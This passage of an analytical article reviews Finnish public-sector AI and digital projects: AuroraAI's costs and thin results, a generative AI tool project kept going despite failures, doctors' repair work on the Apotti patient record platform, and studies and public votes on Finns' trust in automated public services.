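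He also recalls an argument about private providers. Keeping them out of the network might have been anti-competitive, but letting them all in could have led a state service to recommend crystal healing to cancer patients. So people inside the programme had discussed the question of who selects the services.

### What ten million euros bought

The programme ended on 31 December 2022. It had spent €9.7 million of its €11.2 million budget, according to the official final report, *Kansallisen tekoälyohjelma AuroraAI:n (AuroraAI-ohjelma) loppuraportti* (Ruostetsaari 2023). Upkeep for 2023 brought spending to about €10.5 million. Around 85 per cent of the budget was for infrastructure and technical components. The programme delivered a recommendation engine, a shared interface between services and an account in which users could manage their profiles. Independent evaluators concluded that it had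 produced what it was supposed to and had broadly reached its goals, although the goals were so general that this was hard to assess.

Few people used what AuroraAI produced. DigiFinland, a state-owned development company, built the parts that users would see with partners such as the Lutheran Church and the cities of Tampere and Kuopio. According to Alanne (2023), in *Ihmiskeskeisen tietojohtamisen kokonaisratkaisu*, it worked on nine chatbots, two of which reached trial use, and four "How am I doing?" applications, three of which did. It stopped supporting the partners' versions on the day the programme ended, and offered them the source code and their own content so that they could continue on their own. The police and the prison service had placed their own orders. The learning network of services, which was the programme's main purpose, was "still taking shape".

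According to the final report, the Digital and Population Data Services Agency was expected to maintain and develop the core components as part of its normal work. Eight months later, in October 2023, it was announced that maintenance would stop and the network would go offline at the end of the year.

Santeri Räisänen, a technology researcher at the University of Helsinki, writes in FCAI's *What we learned from AuroraAI* that he found AuroraAI running only as a kind of plug-in for a service called Zekki. In Zekki, teenagers and young adults answer ten questions about their lives and then see advice and contacts that social workers have compiled. In some larger municipalities, such as Helsinki and Oulu, AuroraAI added its own recommendation, which was outreach youth work whatever the young person had answered.

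Tupasela goes further and says that the programme never produced any AI-driven system. This seems to contradict the final report, but the two mostly disagree about what counts as such a system. The engine existed as software, but Tupasela found no public pilot that outsiders could examine and in which an algorithm combined different sources of data. A component that gives everybody the same advice hardly meets that description.

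### "Dystopian fantasy"

In November 2023 FCAI's ethics advisory board held a panel on the lessons of AuroraAI. Tupasela asked whether the more mundane improvements needed AI at all, since agencies could achieve many of them by thinking through their procedures and how they share information with each other. He thought the state should be very careful about nudging people towards better lives. Nina Wessberg, an ethics specialist at the research centre VTT and one of Leikas's co-authors, said that modelling a human life digitally raised more worrying questions than those about the technology.

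Niko Ruostetsaari, the ministry official who had written the final report, called such criticism "dystopian fantasy". He said the critics were attacking early plans and visions, not the technology the programme had developed. He gave modest examples of his own, in which the police could tell you that your passport was about to expire, or the tax office could tell you that you needed the patent office instead. When someone in the audience asked what the network had cost and achieved, the ministry answered that it had cost €10 million and that the results were online.

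Ruostetsaari had a point, because a system with one recommendation cannot dominate anybody. But as Räisänen notes, AuroraAI did not send passport reminders or redirect taxpayers either. If the defence can count these undelivered benefits, critics can count risks that the system never created. Ruostetsaari also contributed to the visions, having co-written a 2020 article, quoted by Tupasela, that proposes a "citizen 360-data model" from which information systems could offer services proactively.

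Räisänen was more troubled that nobody could settle what AuroraAI was. People were arguing about the system as it might have been, as the documents described it and as it ran on the servers, and without an agreed account nobody could be held responsible for the result. In his 2025 doctoral thesis, *The Façade of Governmental Innovation*, Räisänen calls this kind of innovation "empty", because those involved keep up the appearance of innovating but produce little. He objects to a "systematic failure to fail well", in which a project ends without anyone admitting what went wrong, rather than to failure itself. The argument is Räisänen's own, though Ruckenstein was one of his three supervisors.

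### The 2020 questions after the closure

Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi made their assessment in 2020, when they had only plans to judge. They noted that the outcomes for citizens were still conceptual, which proved truer than they could have expected.

In Zekki, it was mainly social workers who selected the services, and they compiled the advice by hand. This is sensible for a youth service, but it only partly answers the question of who selects the services, because it avoids the problem in the divorce example, where software would act on a statistical pattern without anyone requesting it. Zekki's users came to it themselves and answered its questions. Zekki also did not combine data from several authorities, which the life-event model depended on.

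Nobody tested whether recommendations would steer people's choices. A test would have required a system with several recommendations to make and some record of what users did next. The developers moved away from goals and rewards, which suggests that they came to share part of the concern, but this does not show how citizens would have behaved.

The question of what AuroraAI should optimise went unanswered, even on paper. In 2022, Leikas and colleagues still could not tell whether the programme was mainly meant to serve the national economy or to help individuals pursue their own goals. A later programme with the same ambitions would have to answer that question first, even if it had better software.

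### Another project that was hard to stop

AuroraAI predates the widespread use of chatbots based on large language models, but better technology does not guarantee that newer projects will fare better. Marta Choroszewicz and Antti Rannisto followed a generative AI project in Finnish public administration for nearly a year and a half. The tool was supposed to help claims specialists find their way through scattered and constantly changing guidance on benefits. The project continued even though the tool had trouble with accuracy, precision and consistency. The University of Eastern Finland summarises their study, published in 2026, in *Generative AI projects persist in public administration, even when AI tools fail*.

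Choroszewicz and Rannisto identify nine justifications that kept the project going. Five concerned the tool, which the team described as efficient, cheap, fair, desirable and good for employees. With the other four, the team defended its way of working, including its speed, boldness and experimentation, and presented every breakdown as a normal part of learning. When the tool still did not produce the expected results, the team said that success depended on changes in the organisation and on the users' AI skills. Ruckenstein had found something similar in "human-centric" design, where people end up adapting to the system.

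People talked about disappointment much as they had with AuroraAI. Ruostetsaari, too, described that programme as experimental by nature and its main results as findings about the law on government data. Unlike AuroraAI, the newer tool had a definite job, and its intended users could say whether it did that job. Language models have also improved so quickly that a tool that failed during the fieldwork might work with a later model, so a team that asks for more time will sometimes be right. This is a good reason to agree in advance on what would count as failure.

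One project is not enough evidence to judge how common the pattern is. Tupasela also sees signs of a more modest approach. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health now leads a network of authorities, companies and researchers exploring almost a dozen separate AI tools, including translation and decision support for doctors.

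## What does she say automation does to trust and to the people who must use it?

Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi thought that Finns' trust in the state would make automation easier to introduce, but that some kinds of automation might then damage that trust. They expected few objections to AuroraAI's promise of timely services because of this trust. But they argued that systems that track individuals, such as AuroraAI and Eksote's risk models, work by surveillance and could weaken social cohesion and create a "culture of distrust". On this basis they defended the laws that kept authorities from freely combining personal data, which in their view set boundaries for the use of data without preventing it.

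The 2020 chapter raises the danger that monitoring could make Finns trust the state less, but offers no evidence that it had done so for anyone. It also does not specify whose trust is at risk. Someone who needs little from the state beyond a tax card may trust it for decades without learning how it treats people on social assistance.

### What a breakage reveals

The REPAIR project studied such questions through failures, because people pay little attention to a system that works. Its researchers use "breakage" for situations that expose what a system depends on, and they assume that a breakage can involve trust as well as technology. Software may therefore run as its programmers intended and still be broken in this sense. According to the funder's description of REPAIR, the researchers want systems to serve equality, openness, autonomy and participation, which they consider central to Nordic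 welfare societies. By that standard, the mistaken tax assessments were largely a failure of openness, because the officials taxpayers could reach could not explain them.

In an example from the 2020 chapter, Suomi24, one of Finland's largest online forums, automated its moderation with a tool from Utopia Analytics. Soon afterwards, messages began to disappear at random, and users suspected an attack on free speech or a malfunctioning AI. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi think the cause was probably an ordinary fault in the forum's own software. Staff restored messages and explained which decisions people made and which the machine made. The episode showed that the AI tool relied on the older software around it, and that users' trust depended on knowing who was moderating them.

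*Anticipatory Repair* (Ruckenstein, Pink and colleagues, 2024) records a conversation from November 2023 between Ruckenstein and the anthropologist Sarah Pink. In it, Ruckenstein points out that a repair made to serve one value can damage another. For example, paying a benefit automatically to everyone entitled to it would serve equality, but the authority would have to go through people's records without waiting for them to apply, which would somewhat reduce their autonomy. The four values alone are not enough to decide such a case.

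Software companies commonly release unfinished products and fix faults as they appear. Lehtiniemi and Heta Tarkkala, the guest editors of a special issue of Science & Technology Studies (2025), think this practice is a poor fit for public services, where a fault can lead to discrimination or undermine the values a service is based on.

### Apotti and the doctors who repair it

Ruckenstein's own article in that issue is about doctors and a patient record platform. In April 2016 a company owned by the HUS hospital district, the city of Helsinki and several other municipalities agreed with the American firm Epic Systems to build Apotti. Epic would supply the software, and the Apotti company would adapt it to Finnish law, language and services. Apotti was meant to replace outdated systems with the world's first integrated platform for health care and social services. It would also collect data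 on work processes and guide professionals by making their actions traceable and comparable.

Hundreds of health care professionals helped prepare the Apotti platform before it launched at Peijas Hospital in November 2018. Doctors soon complained of complicated workflows, poor machine translation and patient information that was hard to find. In a 2021 survey of doctors in the region, fewer than 10 per cent agreed that information systems helped improve the quality of care, compared with 44 per cent before Apotti.

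Ruckenstein (2025), in *The Darker Qualities of Repair*, examines whether the situation had improved by March 2023. She used company materials, public reports, blog posts and news to reconstruct how Apotti came about. Her project also held four workshops in Helsinki with 25 doctors, after the Finnish Medical Society Duodecim published an open invitation. The doctors wrote concrete experiences on sticky notes and discussed them in groups of three to five, while researchers observed and recorded. After two workshops, the team hypothesized that doctors could now see less of a patient's situation, and participants in the last two workshops agreed.

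Much of the doctors' extra work was putting that picture back together, work Ruckenstein calls "corrective clicks". A doctor looking for a cardiologist's instructions had to open one small entry after another, and an entry might contain something irrelevant, such as a note that a nurse had changed a diaper. After a day of this the wrist hurt, and one participant described forgetting the original task while searching.

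"Workflow fixes" are changes that doctors make to suit the platform to their unit. One participant, who also worked as Apotti support, hid tabs on colleagues' screens because the unit used only four of the twenty visible. Somebody has to repeat this for each new employee, and the next update may undo it.

Doctors could also send requests to IT support, though some waited more than a year for an answer. One doctor's unit had made a series of important proposals two years earlier, and only one had led to anything. Apotti now automatically filled in the location code on death certificates, which was about 15 digits long and always the same. Ruckenstein discusses such changes as "cosmetic repair" because they leave the mismatch between the platform and clinical work in place. Another participant compared the repairs to scraping mould off a building and painting over it. The label is a little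 harsh for the death certificate change, which removed a pointless task, though that was a poor result after two years.

The Apotti company could not fix some of the deeper problems. Epic developed its software for insurance-based American health care, and many of the clicks it requires are too deeply embedded to remove easily. One participant said support often replied that it could not fix a problem because the feature belonged to Epic.

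### Repair without learning

Researchers who study repair usually describe it more favourably, as a way for people to learn how a broken system works, improvise and sometimes improve it. Ruckenstein had co-written an article along these lines in 2018. The sociologist Anselm Strauss's term "articulation work" refers to the often invisible effort of fitting different people's tasks together, which also gets an organisation running again. Ruckenstein argues in Science & Technology Studies that neither account fits the Apotti doctors, who repeated the same repairs without the platform getting much better and lost time meant for patients. She therefore asks who loses out when people make repairs and who benefits.

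Whether people chose the technology also matters. The doctors had to use Apotti, but in the interview with Pink, Ruckenstein recalls that people who track their own sleep or exercise do "happy repair work", because they adapt the devices for their own purposes.

Ruckenstein uses the word "repair" very broadly, to cover the reform that brought in Apotti, the doctors' searches for information and the support staff's corrections. She asks how broadly the term can be applied, and prefers to treat repair as a way of looking at a situation. This works well enough for describing the doctors' frustration, but it would be less useful to a hospital manager who wanted to know how much of the clicking came from Apotti and how much any large record system would require.

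The workshops also drew mostly critics. Some background answers were lost to a technical fault, but of the 24 participants whose answers remained, 18 had a negative attitude to Apotti beforehand, five were neutral and one was positive. Ruckenstein had tried to recruit doctors who had praised the platform or helped to build it, and many promised to come but did not. One of them explained afterwards that supporters were tired of being hectored about its shortcomings. Ruckenstein was struck by how uniformly the participants spoke, and maintains that a shared experience counts as evidence when each speaker adds details to it. It is good evidence that the problems exist and of how they arise, but agreement among like-minded colleagues who confirm a hypothesis in front of one another is weak evidence of how many other doctors share it.

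The study provides even less evidence about patients, none of whom took part. Some doctors suspected that Apotti had endangered patients, and one felt that it often had, but testing this would require incident reports or treatment results. Participants also said that doctors saw nine patients a day before Apotti and seven after it, but there were no official data to support these figures. Patients may like parts of the platform that doctors have little reason to mention, such as its customer portal.

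Ruckenstein says doctors are vocal when a system turns them into "click workers" because they are used to being valued, and she wants researchers to look for the same burdens among people who are heard less. This is a sensible place to look, though one of the doctors was thinking of moving to the private sector to get away from Apotti, and benefit applicants cannot leave.

### The case for keeping the platform

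Apotti's managing director told critics in October 2020 that such changes take time and that the benefits might appear only after years of use. This defence was harder to sustain by the time of the workshops, which took place more than four years after the launch at Peijas and included 21 participants who had used Apotti for over a year. Developers also said that users blamed the system for things that were not its fault. Ruckenstein objects more generally to AI developers who treat people as the problem because they are fallible and inconsistent. Still, some of the complaints about Apotti may have been misdirected, since the doctors themselves were unsure what belonged to the system.

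The owners later commissioned an independent assessment of their options. The wellbeing services county of Vantaa and Kerava reports in *Assessment report commissioned by Apotti owners is ready* that the assessors recommended keeping the current form of joint ownership, developing Apotti together and making it more efficient. This counts against the more despairing participants, who wondered whether anyone could still fix the platform. The doctors may still be right about their working days, since the assessors also saw a need for improvement, and a system can be worth keeping because the alternatives are worse.

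### Paying for repair and discussing failure in advance

Ruckenstein first wants organisations to recognise the work of adapting to unfinished technology, which she and her colleagues describe as "extra, unpaid, and unrecognized", and to provide proper resources for it. She also wants them to treat implementation as part of design, so that the designers' job continues after the software arrives at the workplace.

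Apotti suggests that neither paying doctors for the time they spend clicking through the system nor budgeting for repair is enough. Some health care professionals had formal support roles and spent between 10 and 50 per cent of their time on Apotti, and hundreds had helped before the launch. But the workshop participants lacked interest from management afterwards and somebody with the authority to change Epic's software. Paying doctors for the extra work would be fairer, but patients would still have to wait. A repair budget might do more good if it made the cost visible to whoever signs the next contract.

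Her third remedy is to talk about likely failures before they happen. REPAIR's researchers ran workshops using the Data Ethics Decision Aid, a tool from Utrecht University's Data School. The school's founder, Mirko Schäfer, collaborated with the project. Ruckenstein describes the tool as a conversational aid for people who work on data and algorithmic projects, and stresses that it is "not really an assessment tool". Different people handle the software, the user interface, security and the organisation, and the workshop lets them discuss at the start what could go wrong. She thinks regulators want this kind of foresight, but that their demands do not necessarily reach everyday work.

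Ruckenstein uses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of what such foresight should prevent. She recounts that the public learned in 2019 that the Dutch tax authorities had used algorithmic modelling to create risk profiles and look for benefit fraud. A parliamentary report later concluded that the authorities had unfairly targeted poor families. The prime minister and cabinet had to step down, and the Netherlands has since invested in more responsible practices and new checks on public-sector algorithms. Ruckenstein regards the scandal as a breakage of shared values because the state punished people for being poor, which would have been just as unjust if the software had made no technical errors.

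If a Dutch official had warned at a workshop that the profiles would single out poor families, managers who were willing to listen might have changed the model or the way officials treated the people it flagged. Otherwise the project would have gone ahead, perhaps with the objection noted in its files. In the interview, Ruckenstein gives no example of a project that the Data Ethics Decision Aid stopped or altered. AuroraAI's ethics board may have come too late to influence the programme's goals, but the law did keep Eksote from introducing its automatic alarms.

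Besides conversation, Ruckenstein looks to regulation, which she suggests thinking of as a form of repair that helps people build better systems. She accepts that a system that conflicts with values such as privacy or equity may be beyond repair and need shutting down. *Repairing AI* (2025) likewise presents repair as one approach to responsible AI alongside regulation, and counts policy decisions among the possible repairs. But somebody must have the power to make those decisions. A workshop would be worth more if participants could send a project back, or if an authority had to answer their objections publicly before going ahead.

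### Trust in the institution and trust in the machine

Independent researchers have since asked Finns about some of this directly. For *Trust‐Affording Action*, Rannisto and Vainionpää (2025) followed a small group between 2020 and 2023. Ten people of different ages, occupations and attitudes to technology kept diaries about Koronavilkku, the national Covid-19 contact tracing app, and then gave interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. Later rounds added five people and covered other services. In the last round, five participants who had used Kela's services discussed a fictional use of AI in social assistance.

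The participants mostly judged the organisation behind a system rather than the system. A 34-year-old animal care worker reasoned that AI used at Kela should be trustworthy in principle because the government owns Kela. An electrician who was otherwise sceptical of AI trusted the state to handle information more precisely. Both answers support Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi's view that trust in the state makes automation easier to introduce. A retired teacher added that people do not need to think about technology when it works well, which is also why REPAIR studies breakages.

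The findings give less support to the fear of a culture of distrust. Participants became suspicious when an app behaved oddly or when they did not know where their data went, but Rannisto and Vainionpää did not find that automation had turned them against public institutions. However, nobody in the Kela round had lost money to the imaginary system, and five people cannot represent Kela's customers. Rannisto also works part-time for Solita, a consultancy that helped to develop Koronavilkku, though he had no part in that project. He and Vainionpää note that algorithmic government has not yet caused wide public debate in Finland, unlike in the Netherlands, so the participants' trust had not been tested in a comparable way.

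People who depend on benefits had more to complain about. For *Experiencing Social Exclusion and Distrust* (2025), Palukka, Koski and colleagues held seven two-hour discussions in 2023 and 2024 with 35 people who were in mental health rehabilitation or trained to support others from their own experience. They were aged 28 to 55, and all were unemployed or on a disability pension. They found it hard to trust officials they never met, and suspected that the officials distrusted them too. Most did not describe a lack of digital skills as their problem. One participant had to apply for social assistance every month and send bank statements each time, although Kela can already consult the national income register. This closely resembles the unpaid work that Ruckenstein found among doctors, and the person doing it may be waiting for money to live on.

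Automation was only part of the trouble, though. The participant who said "we are just cases on paper" distrusted decisions made online by "anonymous and faceless people", meaning officials. Others could not afford a laptop, or fell between the categories of unemployed and unfit for work. Palukka and colleagues acknowledge that punitive treatment of claimants is older than automation, and that earlier cuts to benefits and services may have caused some of the distrust. Their study shows that Nordic trust is not evenly shared, but without a comparison group of claimants who dealt with officials in person, it cannot establish how much of the distrust comes from software.

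Sitra's *Summary* covers a much larger public discussion, which the future fund Sitra and the technology company Reaktor organised online in September 2025. A total of 6,429 people cast 352,929 votes on 194 statements about AI in public services, most of them proposed by participants. One statement, close to the idea behind AuroraAI and Eksote's models, was that AI should be allowed to combine even sensitive information about a person or family so that services could provide support earlier. Of the participants the platform classed as positive about AI, 57 per cent agreed. In the much larger cautious group, 10 per cent agreed and 73 per cent disagreed. Combining the two groups' votes gives roughly 24 per cent in favour and 58 per cent against.

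So Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi may have underestimated how readily Finns would object. They had expected little opposition to the aim of timely services. Most of these participants rejected a means of achieving that aim, not the aim itself, but they did so even though the statement named the benefit as well as the data. Their answers fit the other half of the argument better, since people seem wary of being monitored even for their own good. Most also wanted to know whether a human or a machine had made a decision about them. Of the 2,327 people who voted on the matter, 88 per cent rejected the statement that they did not need to know this. Finnish law has required authorities to disclose fully automated decisions since 2023, so some participants may have been asking for a right they already had.

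These percentages do not describe the Finnish population. Reaktor's *Finns want AI in public services to be transparent, European, and human-led* (2026) reports that letters were sent to 10,000 randomly selected people, but anyone interested could join. Many participants were highly educated and most lived in cities. More than a thousand voted only once. The organisers did not define AI, so some people may have been thinking of chatbots and others of benefit systems. Traficom's *Artificial intelligence is becoming more common in everyday life* reports a more even division in a separate online survey of 3,000 consumers. When asked to describe AI in general, 19 per cent chose sceptical words and 17 per cent chose words that emphasised its usefulness.

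Sitra and Reaktor turned the discussion into a rulebook for AI in public services, which includes a sample instruction for a language model to protect privacy, let people decide and preserve social trust. Marko Aalto of Reaktor concedes that such instructions meet only some of the needs. He thinks the most effective approach is to control which data and tools an AI can use, as the law had done in Eksote's case.
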